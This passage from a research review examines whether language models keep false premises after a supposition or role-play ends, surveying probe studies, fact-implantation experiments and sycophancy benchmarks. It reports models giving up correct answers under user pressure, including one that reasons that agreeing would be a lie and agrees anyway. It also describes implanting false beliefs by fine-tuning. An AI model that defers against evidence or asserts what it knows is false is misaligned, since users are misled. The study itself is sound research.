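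They applied this stricter probe to two scripted conversations, replayed as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. In both cases, the margin stayed roughly the same for general questions but became negative for questions about the topic. The model's own answers changed in a similar way, as the accuracy table shows.

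| Questions | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The second row shows that the effect extended somewhat beyond the topic. Questions about identity, such as whether Gemma is a large language model, counted as general, but a conversation in which Gemma claimed to be a god made its answers to them much less accurate. The consciousness results depend on counting "no" as the factual answer to whether a model has subjective experiences, which some philosophers would dispute. That objection applies less to the chakra conversation.

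The researchers chose which layer to probe partly by how well the classifier handled general questions in these same conversations. This may have made general knowledge look more stable than it was. However, the probe began to work about a third of the way through the model, and the order of the results was the same in every layer after that.

The margin changed in much the same way when the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, so the reversal did not depend on the scripted replies. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the margin moved back and forth depending on which side was speaking. A lasting change of belief would not reverse with every turn, and Lampinen and colleagues interpret the results as role-play.

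The effect also seemed to depend on model size. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a similar but somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4-billion version hardly changed. Size itself may not be the cause, since the smallest model may have been worse at following the conversation. Still, the results suggest that the problem won't disappear as models improve.

In a further experiment, which resembles an exit cue, the researchers ended the chakra conversation with a turn in which the user says that the model was being evaluated and asks it to report anything problematic in its replies. The model then criticises what it said. The margin for chakra questions moved a long way back towards its original value but did not become positive again. Unexpectedly, the margin for questions about general facts fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly. This intervention was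 much stronger than "setting that aside", because the model's criticism identified which claims were misleading.

### When the premise is marked as fiction

Lampinen and colleagues also tested explicit fiction. The user asked for a science-fiction story, the model wrote one, and the researchers then asked factual questions about the story's subject. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely moved the margin. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and shares the tested model's name, moved it more, but still much less than the consciousness conversation did.

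The label "fiction" may only partly explain the difference between the conversations and the stories. In the conversations, the model makes the false claims about itself, in the first person and over several turns, whereas in the stories it writes a single reply about other characters. An experimenter could isolate the label's effect by replaying the chakra conversation unchanged except for an opening line such as "Let's write a scene in which an AI believes it is a god."

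The word "suppose" marks a premise as clearly as a request for a story does, but the user then asks questions and the model answers as if the premise were true, as in the conversations. The results therefore don't predict whether ten turns of supposing that Paris is in Italy would reverse the margin or leave it almost unchanged.

A fiction's familiarity may also matter. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how treating some statements that were neither true nor false as true changed the classification of other statements. Across 21 models, well-known fiction disrupted the classification less than invented material the models could not have seen. An experiment on supposition could compare "suppose Sherlock Holmes were real" with a premise about a character invented for the test.

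### Personas that barely move the score

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, reached a different conclusion about role-play. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five typical characters from past eras. For each persona, they wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed, such as the view from Darwin's time that a luminiferous aether transmits light. They compared these with 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected.

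A system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, made Llama identify itself as the historical figure in every test. The prompt had only a small effect on the truth probe's scores. They fell for all kinds of statement, but less for the falsehoods the persona would have believed. This difference appeared for all 15 personas, but it was too small to place those falsehoods among the true statements. Giving the model up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life had a similar but smaller effect.

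The researchers also tried three kinds of training. The first was fine-tuning on 300 answers in the persona's voice. The second, Open Character Training, trains a model on a written account of a character's outlook and then on the character's descriptions of itself. The third used bad medical advice, not the historical figures, and produced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too.

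To compare the results, Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also challenged the model after it asserted a false claim, telling it "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked it a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
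|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The 0.12 figure comes from layer 30. At layer 56, where the probe worked more reliably on text formatted as a conversation, the figure was 0.20. Open Character Training also made the model deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. So some training changed both the answers and the truth scores, while persona fine-tuning mostly changed the answers.

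However, defending a claim is not a reliable sign that the model represents it as true. The shift of 0.28 applies to false claims that deny or praise historical atrocities. The misaligned models also often defended false claims about neutral subjects, even though the truth scores of those claims had hardly moved. Truth scores matched what the model defended somewhat better among the fine-tuned personas. The model defended about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above it.

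### How both results can be right

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why one found a reversal and the other a slight shift.

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| How the role begins | The model makes unusual claims over several turns | A prompt describes a historical person |
| What the probe scores | "Yes" or "No" in the model's reply | A complete statement in the user's message |
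| Measure | The gap between two opposite answers | The position between typical false and true statements |

The content of the prompts seems the most likely explanation. The chakra conversation contains repeated assertions of the kind of claim the questions test. Darwin's persona prompt gives his period, style and areas of knowledge, but does not mention the aether. To represent the aether as real, the model would have to work out what being Darwin implies and then apply it to a statement in someone else's message.

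The position of the probe could also matter, though it probably does not explain the difference alone. When the model processes its own "Yes", its activations may reflect whether that answer fits the role it is playing, whereas a statement from the user gives it no role to play. But when Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the model's turn, their results did not change significantly.

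The results may also be closer than they look, because the studies use different measures. A margin becomes negative when the non-factual answer scores even slightly higher than the factual one, though both may remain close to the boundary between true and false. Sturgeon and colleagues' scale measures how far a claim has moved but does not compare the claim with its opposite. Running both kinds of prompt on one model, with both measures, would show which of these differences matter.

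### Belief depth

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that content matters. The researchers also used Llama 3.3 70B, but their prompts argued directly for a false fact. They studied how deeply a model believes an implanted fact. They call a belief deep if it affects the model's reasoning on related subjects, survives challenge, and resembles genuine knowledge in the model's activations.

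One of their 24 false facts was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether it generalised, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven or to estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, which depend partly on how hot the ovens run. They compared three ways of implanting each fact:

- Prompting used the most effective of 20 persuasive system prompts.
- Mechanistic editing altered the parameters associated with the fact.
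- Synthetic document fine-tuning trained the model on tens of thousands of invented documents that treated the fact as true.

When given false facts in a prompt, the model at first used most of them in its work, and the standard truth probe usually scored them as true and the real facts as false. The exceptions were mainly claims that contradicted basic knowledge. But the model often gave up the prompted beliefs when Slocum and colleagues told it to answer from common sense and first principles, or had another model argue against them. Most of the beliefs implanted by document training survived these challenges. The instruction to scrutinise its beliefs also lowered the truth scores of the prompted facts more than those of the facts implanted by document training.

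This instruction resembles an exit cue, but it also states that something is false. The result suggests that a high truth score under a prompt can be temporary, as it should be when the premise is only supposed.

In another setup, even closer to supposing, Slocum and colleagues put a false fact in the prompt and told the model to pretend to believe it. The model did so across a variety of tests, so using a premise consistently is not enough to distinguish belief from pretence. In scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm, the pretending model was much less likely than the document-trained model to give it, at least for subtle technical falsehoods and false accounts of recent events. Avoiding harm is a good reason to stop pretending but not to give up a belief.

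The researchers also trained a stricter probe to detect implanted facts. In a smaller Llama model, it detected most of them, but not the most plausible ones implanted by training on documents. One feature it used responds to "what if" questions, such as how long a snail would take to go around the moon, so the model may represent some implanted facts partly as hypotheticals. Other features it used seem to reflect quirks of the invented documents, such as how often they describe a fact as surprising.

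### A false fact in the prompt

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put a false fact in the system prompt of an ordinary model, Qwen3-8B, inside a tag labelled "facts", and gave the model tasks that depended on the fact. They counted the model as believing the fact only if it acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt in its answer or its reasoning.

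The unmodified model rarely met that standard. When it used a false fact in these tasks, it almost always named the prompt as the source, with phrases such as "the provided facts state". It cited the prompt less consistently on another set of 80 facts, where it acted on the fact in 30% of responses and did so without citing the prompt in 8%.

Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens to see how the model represented the facts internally. This method estimates how activations in a middle layer would affect the model's final output, and lists the words they make more likely. The researchers counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken". The unmodified model averaged 0.534 such words at the end of a false fact, compared with 0.007 at the end of a true one. So the model's activations already reflected the conflict at the end of the fact, before the model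 received a question.

The researchers then trained a version of the model to treat any fact in the tag as real. They used many documents, each written as though a particular false fact were true, and put each document's fact in the prompt. Given false facts that it had not seen in training, this version averaged only 0.013 falsity words. When a user asked whether the fact was accurate and then objected twice, the unmodified model still asserted the fact in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained one in 47%.

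The unmodified model's behaviour looks more like supposing than believing. It can draw conclusions from the premise, but it attributes the premise to the prompt, registers it as false and almost never defends it. In AGM terms, it answers from something like K∗φ while its parameters still provide information from K.

Two of these signs are weaker than they first appear. Someone can name the source of a claim and still believe it, as when they say they read it in an encyclopedia. A conversation also counted as a failure if the model rejected the fact in its first reply, so the 0.6% does not mean that the model accepted the fact and then gave it up in nearly every conversation. The opening question asked whether the fact was accurate, which invites the model to judge the premise rather than reason from it.

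A model might also retract any claim, true or false, when a user objects. The personas that Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned did not retract all claims equally readily. They defended 64.9% of the true statements that the person would have accepted, but only 14.2% of the false ones.

The prompt presented the false fact as information rather than as a supposition. An unmodified model therefore seems to treat some assertions much like suppositions. This is helpful when the assertion is false, but the model should normally accept a user's report of a real event that happened after its training.

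### What a probe may be measuring

Opposite day showed that a probe can reach high accuracy by detecting the expected answer instead of the true one. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues more generally for linking probe scores to answers instead of concepts. Adding opposite-day examples to the training data rules out one such confusion, but a probe could still respond to what suits the current role, what most people believe, or what someone in the text would say.

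Sturgeon and colleagues tested one of these possibilities by training a second classifier to separate the falsehoods a persona would have believed from those it would have rejected. The classifier reached 95.2% accuracy, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's (cosine similarity −0.003), so the truth probe was not simply detecting what Darwin would say. The second classifier may have partly detected plausibility, though, because an outdated scientific theory usually sounds more reasonable than a made-up falsehood.

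A representation can also change in ways that have little to do with truth. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-7B fictional medical evidence in which a toaster was the treatment. After about six mentions, a probe classified "toaster" as a medical intervention. Random medical text of similar length did not have this effect. The paper calls this a rapid loss of the model's original knowledge, but the parameters had not changed, and the probe measured what kind of thing the word referred to, not whether toasters work as a treatment. A person reading the same text would also start to understand "toaster" as the name of a treatment.

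Even a good truth probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether the model uses it by steering, which Xu and colleagues used to reduce errors in belief revision. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering Gemma in one direction made it more likely to answer "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made it more likely to answer "no" to chakra questions. After the consciousness conversation, the effect was much the same as with no conversation. Because the same direction can have different effects in different contexts, a changed probe score may mean that the model's assessment has changed or that the probe no longer measures the same thing.

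A test of leakage could record the truth score with every answer. The table gives possible interpretations of the final results if the probe still works on unrelated facts and the control shows no shift.

| Answer after the exit cue | Score for "Paris is in Italy" | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| France | Back to its original level | The premise no longer affects either measure. |
| France | Still raised | The premise has left a trace that the answer does not reveal. |
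| Italy | Back to its original level | The model gives an answer that it does not represent as true. |
| Italy | Still raised | The premise still affects both the answer and the representation. |

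## Sycophancy, misread scope, role-play or unreliable belief

If a model says after an exit cue that Paris is in Italy, it has made a mistake, but the answer alone isn't enough to identify the cause. The model may be deferring to the user, who introduced the premise. It may have misread the scope of the premise and be answering as if the supposition still held. It may be continuing a role it took on during the hypothetical. Or it may have had no stable belief about Paris to return to. A developer would need a different remedy in each case.

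### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Does it matter who introduced the premise? | Does it matter whether the user endorses it? | What does an exit cue do? | What happens to the internal representation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Yes, leakage is greater if the user did. | Yes, a great deal. | It removes most leakage, because the user no longer seems to hold the view. | It may not move, if the model is only saying what the user wants to hear. |
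| Misread scope | No. | Only if the model then takes the premise as information. | It removes leakage if it is clear enough. | It follows the premise until the model registers the cue. |
| Role-play | Less than what the model itself has said in the role. | No. | It works if it ends the role, for example by asking the model to answer as itself. | It shifts on subjects where the role has its own views. |
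| Unreliable belief | No. | A little, as any further mention would. | It does little. | It moves easily, even when nobody supposes anything. |

Three of the four explanations predict that a good exit cue will help, so showing that a cue works does little to show which explanation is right. An experimenter would have to vary several things at once. The premise could come from the user in one version and from a textbook exercise pasted by the user in another. If leakage falls sharply in the second version, the model was probably deferring to the user. If leakage is the same in both but disappears when the user writes "that was only hypothetical", the model had probably misread the scope.

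Role-play brings in beliefs that the premise doesn't imply. Suppose a user asks a model to assume, as a medieval physician would, that bleeding cures fevers. A model that only misread the premise's scope might keep recommending bleeding after the exit cue. One still playing the physician might also explain other illnesses by the four humours.

If a belief is unreliable, the model's answers should vary even before the user asks it to suppose anything. If a model places an obscure village in France in 60% of runs and in Italy in 40%, almost any conversation about Italy could change those proportions. A matched control conversation would change them too, so the leakage measured against that control could still be small. Unreliable belief is a more plausible explanation for obscure facts than for the location of Paris. The causes can also combine, since a user can more easily sway a model that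 was already unsure.

Neither *MemTrapBench* nor the debates that Geng and colleagues ran can separate these causes.

### Deferring to a user who has no opinion

Sycophancy is a shift towards what the user says or seems to want that the evidence does not justify. A user who writes "suppose Paris were in Italy" has not claimed that it is, or shown any sign of wanting to hear so later. After the user writes "setting that aside", the model could only be sycophantic if it inferred an opinion from the choice of premise. People do make this inference, for example when someone who suspects Tom says "suppose for a moment that Tom took the money".

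Research on sycophancy almost always uses asserted claims, but can still show what models respond to. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. They kept the questions that the models answered correctly and added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong option. The sentence attributed that option to the user, an unnamed acquaintance, an expert, a textbook, several agreeing sources or a lookup tool.

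Apparently credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user did. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually followed the source. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. The user still had some special influence, since an unsupported claim had more effect when it came from the user than when it came from an acquaintance.

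In another experiment, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. Separate checks confirmed that the models understood who would see the answer and could act on that information. This counts against the idea that a model judges the user to be wrong but agrees to please them. It doesn't rule out habit, since training that rewards agreement could produce a model that agrees even when there is nobody to please.

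The models that resisted users' suggestions also resisted better evidence. On a set of questions where the suggested answer was correct half the time, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% of those from a more credible source. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%, respectively.

To look for a shared cause, Shapira and colleagues examined two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each of a model's billions of weights, they estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce the probability of the model's sycophantic answers. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set to zero the 1,000 remaining weights with the largest estimated reductions. The table shows some of the effects. Its last row is in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which shows a change in the probability p even when the final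 answer stays the same.

| | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned when the user disagreed or expressed doubt | 57.4% | 37.5% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user wished for another answer | 57.7% | 38.7% | 73.6% | 36.0% |
| Shift towards a correct answer given by a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

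Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect on sycophancy. The targeted change left scores on most general tests close to the original, but it made the models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, even though no such corrections were used to choose the weights.

The researchers then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, to represent ordinary updating. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as those selected for sycophancy. Two selections for sycophancy, using different samples of the data, shared 70% to 85% of their weights. The overlap between sycophancy and ordinary updating was therefore less than half of the overlap between the two sycophancy selections, which supports a partly shared mechanism but doesn't rule out a separate one.

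The row about wishes also suggests that updating is not the whole explanation. A user who says they really want the answer to be B has given no evidence for B, yet both models often switched to it. Although these models are old and small, and the researchers did not report the same test on the newer ones, the result counts against the view that models respond only to what looks like evidence.

If sycophancy is mostly excessive updating, it should cause little leakage, because a supposition offers no evidence to overrate. To test this, the experiment could add a condition in which the user writes "suppose the answer were B" and then "setting that aside, which option is correct?" It would also need a control with a neutral sentence that mentions B, since naming an option may itself make the model more likely to choose it.

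### How much a user's opinion should count

A researcher can't call a shift excessive without knowing how large it should have been. To address this, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, asked models to estimate how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether a behaviour was acceptable in a given country. Each question came in three versions. One included no opinion, one included a named person's belief in a particular outcome, and one replaced that person with "I".

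The first measure is the change in log-odds from the second version to the third. It removes the effect the opinion would have had no matter who expressed it. The table gives the results when the models stated a probability directly.

| Model | Effect of a third party's opinion | Additional effect when it was the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.323 | 0.075 |
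| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 |

With natural logarithms, an additional effect of 0.069 would raise a probability of 50% to about 52%, while 1.163 would raise it to 76%. GPT-4o mini's answers shifted mostly because an opinion was present, regardless of who held it, while the smallest Llama model's answers shifted only because the opinion was the user's. These are small or inexpensive models, so the table does not show how current leading models behave.

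The second measure compares the model's answer with what Bayes' rule implies from its own earlier estimates. Let X be the outcome and E some evidence. The model states how likely X is, how likely E would be if X were true and how likely E would be if X were false. Then

P\*(X | E) = P(E | X)P(X) / [P(E | X)P(X) + P(E | not X)P(not X)]

For example, if the model gives X a probability of 0.5, and gives E a probability of 0.6 if X is true and 0.3 if X is false, its probability for X given E should be 0.3 / 0.45, or about 0.67. Suppose that, given E, it answers 0.75 when the prompt leaves out the user's opinion and 0.85 when the prompt includes it. Including the opinion increases the error from 0.08 to 0.18.

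If the model had started at 0.55 and moved to 0.65, the same deference would have reduced its error. Atwell and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-4o mini. Its error rose by 0.097 when it had already moved too far and then moved further towards the user, and fell by 0.104 when it had moved too little. The two effects nearly cancelled out across all cases, so a sycophantic model can look more rational on average.

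The Bayesian target leaves out the user's opinion, even though an opinion can be evidence. A model that sensibly gave some weight to a knowledgeable user would count as less rational on this measure. The problem is smaller for supposition, where Bayes' rule gives a simple benchmark. Let φ be the premise:

odds of φ after the supposition = odds of φ before × P(user supposes φ | φ) / P(user supposes φ | not φ)

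If people were equally likely to suppose φ whether or not it was true, the last fraction would be 1 and the model's belief should not change. But people usually say "suppose Paris *were* in Italy" when they know that it isn't, which makes the fraction less than 1. If the fraction were ½, a model that gave φ a probability of 10% should lower it to about 5%. So for an ordinary counterfactual, a perfect Bayesian would slightly lower its probability for the premise, and any increase is excessive. The remark about Tom and the money is different, because people may be more likely to make it if he took the money.

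### How a premise becomes accepted

A supposition is also an instruction, and the grammar of instructions affects how much models agree. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, put matched pairs of sentences at the end of a question. One member of a pair nudged the model towards an answer and the other away from it, as in "It is probably the case" and "It is probably not the case". The score is

S = log₁₀[P(answer | nudge towards it) / P(answer | nudge away from it)]

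If a model answers yes in 80% of cases when nudged towards yes and in 40% when nudged away from it, S is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. An S of 0 means the nudge made no difference.

The researchers tested six models on questions without an agreed right answer: moral dilemmas, debate questions and comparisons between two written answers. Commands beginning "Consider that" swayed the models most consistently, and their effect grew as the wording became more certain. When Llama 4 Scout compared written answers, its score for commands rose from 0.28 with "maybe" to 1.83 with "certainly". At that level, it was about 68 times as likely to choose an answer when nudged towards it as when nudged away. Questions such as "Isn't it certainly A?" had almost no effect on the same model. On the moral dilemmas, however, plain statements had more effect than commands on Mistral Large 3 at every level of certainty.

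"Consider that" is the closest of these wordings to "suppose", which makes the result hard to classify. Bhalla and Gligorić treat any shift as sycophancy because the sentence adds no facts. But a model that read "Consider that it's certainly A" as an assumption would be right to answer A. It would have misread the scope without deferring to anybody's opinion. Asking the question again, prefaced with "setting that aside", would help distinguish misread scope from sycophancy.

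The same study found that telling a model not to be sycophantic is an unreliable remedy and can increase the effect. A better remedy used ten worked examples on debate questions. In each, the model stated what the user's wording suggested, what it would answer if the wording suggested the opposite, what general knowledge implied, and what it would say if it ignored the user's assumption, and then gave a final answer. With this method, Claude Opus 4.6's score for the most certain wordings fell from 1.40 to 0.02. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, ended up at −0.374, meaning it tended to answer against the user's suggestion. The equivalent mistake after a supposition would be to conclude that a stranger's coat is *not* red because someone had supposed that it was.

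A false presupposition is less clearly marked as an assumption than a supposition is. Someone who asks how the weight sensors under traffic lights work takes for granted that they exist. If the model answers without objecting, the premise becomes part of the conversation even though nobody has stated or defended it.

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) followed 100 conversations that began with questions of this kind. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who firmly believed the false premise and made a new argument or appeal at each of up to 25 turns. A judge, also Claude Sonnet 5, scored each reply from 4 (rejecting the premise) to 0 (asserting it as a general truth in the model's own voice). A reply scored 2 if it granted part of the user's point under some condition, and 1 if it mostly agreed and buried the correction. Only a score of 0 counted as a collapse. A human annotator agreed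 with 88% of a sample of the judge's verdicts.

| Model | Collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Collapses with the correct fact still in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | Not available |

The collapse rates include the 2% to 8% of conversations in which the model failed to give the correct fact in its first reply. The last column covers only collapses where the researchers could read the model's reasoning. In one conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning at the twelfth turn that agreeing would be a lie and that it would add a note correcting it, but its reply agreed without the note.

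This looks much more like ordinary sycophancy than Shapira and colleagues' results do. The judge's score fell after 44.3% of emotional appeals but only 20.0% of appeals to logic, which also suggests sycophancy. However, the simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model was already giving way. The two studies are compatible if a single statement of opinion works mainly as weak evidence and prolonged insistence mainly as pressure.

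A user who ends a supposition exerts no such pressure, so the collapse rates are weak evidence of how often suppositions leak. Tang and colleagues did not count a reply as a collapse if it stated the false premise only conditionally, which is the form a correct answer under a supposition takes. A researcher could use the same distinction in a long hypothetical, recording when a model switches from "the tower *would be* in Italy" to "the tower *is* in Italy". If leakage was greater after the switch, the model's own wording would be a likely cause.

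### Separating deference from evidence

Studies of internal representations can vary a source's reliability separately from the instruction to defer. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B factual questions after presenting a false claim, such as that Fiat made the Infiniti QX, a Nissan car. In some versions, they attributed the claim to *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or to an anonymous Reddit post. In others, they told the model either to trust its own knowledge or to treat the user's input as authoritative.

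The researchers took the model's activations at many points in its reasoning and inserted each one into a separate run, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They then checked whether the resulting text gave the true answer or the false one. The score is the share of points that yielded the true answer minus the share that yielded the false one, so it is negative when the false answer was more common.

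| What came before the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, stated without a source | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false claim, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
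| The false claim, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Changing the source moved the score by 0.18 in Gemma and 0.07 in Llama, so a source's apparent reliability matters even when the claim stays the same. Changing the instruction had two to three times as much effect. Both models gave an unsourced claim nearly as much weight as one from an encyclopedia. This differs from what Shapira and colleagues found with users' opinions, perhaps because "I believe the answer is B" sounds less certain than a flat statement.

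A model that follows an instruction to treat the user as authoritative is being obedient, not sycophantic. "Suppose" is also an instruction, so it should move the score while the premise is in force. Testing for leakage would require checking whether the score recovers after the exit cue, which this study did not do. Unlike a truth probe, the score measures how prominent an answer is in the model's processing, and a model would have to represent "Fiat" even while rejecting it.

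Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also strengthened the representation of the answer that a model had not chosen. On the factual questions, this moved the final probabilities in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The representations therefore affect answers to some extent. If they stayed shifted after a supposition, later answers could shift too, even if the user had clearly said that the supposition was over.

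### Whether there is a belief to return to

The fourth explanation, unreliable belief, assumes that a language model can have beliefs. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that only some models can. They grant that a model's internal states represent the world, and argue that such a state is a belief if it is defective when false. For example, someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who imagines it has not.

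On this view, a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs. Its states only need to help predict what comes next, whether or not they are true. Its training data also contains contradictions, so there is no reason to require the model to be consistent. Training that rewards truthful answers can give these states a new purpose, which is to be true, and they can then count as beliefs. Contradictions among them become a fault because contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

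Whether leakage counts as a failure depends on what the model was trained to do. A purely pre-trained model that writes "Italy" after a conversation full of statements that Paris is in Italy may have predicted the text well, and is not being irrational. If a developer has trained an assistant to be truthful, the same answer is a failure by the assistant's own standard. However, Hofweber and colleagues point out that human raters can only reward what they believe to be true. If raters also reward agreement, training might give the model's states a second purpose, to please, which would conflict with truthfulness.

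They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a sentence p. Ask "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that amount to yes, then of all those that amount to no:

credence in p = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

If a model assigns a probability of 0.72 to some form of yes or no answer that means yes, 0.08 to those that mean no, and 0.20 to replies that avoid the question, its credence is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9. The formula fits the definition of a stated belief but, as they note, fails for a model that lies. It also can't distinguish believing from supposing. During the Paris supposition, a cooperative model will answer "yes" when asked whether Paris is in Italy, so the formula will assign that claim a high credence. Only answers given before the supposition starts or after it ends can count as measures of belief.

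*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) questions whether a model has a single set of beliefs. The paper treats changing what models know by altering their weights as a form of belief revision. One of its 12 open problems is whether a language model resembles an agent with its own beliefs, a simulator that expresses different agents' beliefs depending on the context, or a database that people fill with information.

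Leakage means something different in each case. In an agent, it is a failure to return from K∗φ to K. In a simulator, it may be a failure to switch back to the right speaker. In a database, it is a retrieval error, which can be fully described without the word "belief".

The paper's experiments give some reason for caution about consistency. They used a model trained from scratch on sentences generated from known facts, so the conclusions an ideal Bayesian would draw from a new fact could be calculated exactly. After an edit, the model's probabilities for related facts did not match the ideal ones. The edit changed the model's weights, which supposing does not do, so this result is not evidence about exit cues. It does suggest that one fact in a language model can change while the facts that depend on it stay the same, as when a model moves Paris back to France but not the Eiffel Tower.

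Unreliable belief is still not a good general explanation of leakage. A model that answers "France" in 99% of runs, across many wordings and after unrelated conversations, has a stable disposition to give that answer, whether or not the disposition counts as a belief. If that disposition changes only after a supposition about Paris, the supposition is a more likely cause than unreliable belief.

### Whose answer it is

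On the simulator view, an answer of "Italy" may express the belief of a character the model is playing, not a false belief of the model's own. The truth probes whose readings reversed during scripted conversations, and changed back and forth with the speaker, fit this account. It works best for hypotheticals about the model itself, such as "suppose you were conscious", where the model answers in the first person. It fits "Suppose Paris were in Italy" less well, because that premise describes a place and doesn't give the model a character to play.

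After the exit cue, the user is talking to the assistant, so an answer from another character is an error even if that character is perfectly consistent. If the answer is role-play, the error is in the choice of speaker rather than in the belief.

To choose correctly, a model has to distinguish saying something from vouching for it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Assertion and Belief* with a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since it often rains without people knowing it. But it sounds absurd as an assertion, because a person who asserts that it is raining presents themselves as believing it. It doesn't sound absurd if the speaker reads "It is raining" from a worksheet and adds the rest as their own comment, or if they only suppose that the whole sentence is true.

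Twelve models judged 200 sentences of this form, spoken by a character called Robin. When Robin read the first half aloud from a worksheet instead of asserting it, the share of sentences that the models accepted rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. For ordinary coherent sentences, it rose by 6 and 15 points. When Robin denied believing something that was not on the worksheet, acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. So the models responded to whether Robin was vouching for the sentence, not just to the presence of a worksheet.

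They seem to have done so partly by remembering the puzzle. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in their reasoning more than 89% of the time. The models were also inconsistent about Robin. Many ruled out the Moorean sentence when asked what Robin would say in a situation where Robin has good evidence for a claim but doesn't believe it. The same models included that situation when asked what would lead Robin to say the sentence. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers.

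A model that can judge Robin may fail to apply the distinction to its own earlier replies and treat "the tower is in Italy" as a claim it made sincerely. Moore's puzzle suggests a test. After the exit cue, a researcher could ask "Where is Paris?" in one copy of the conversation and "Do you believe that Paris is in Italy?" in another. A model that answers "Italy" and "no" is probably still speaking within the supposition or a role. If it answers "Italy" and "yes", it has either changed its stated belief or taken the second question as part of the supposition or role too.

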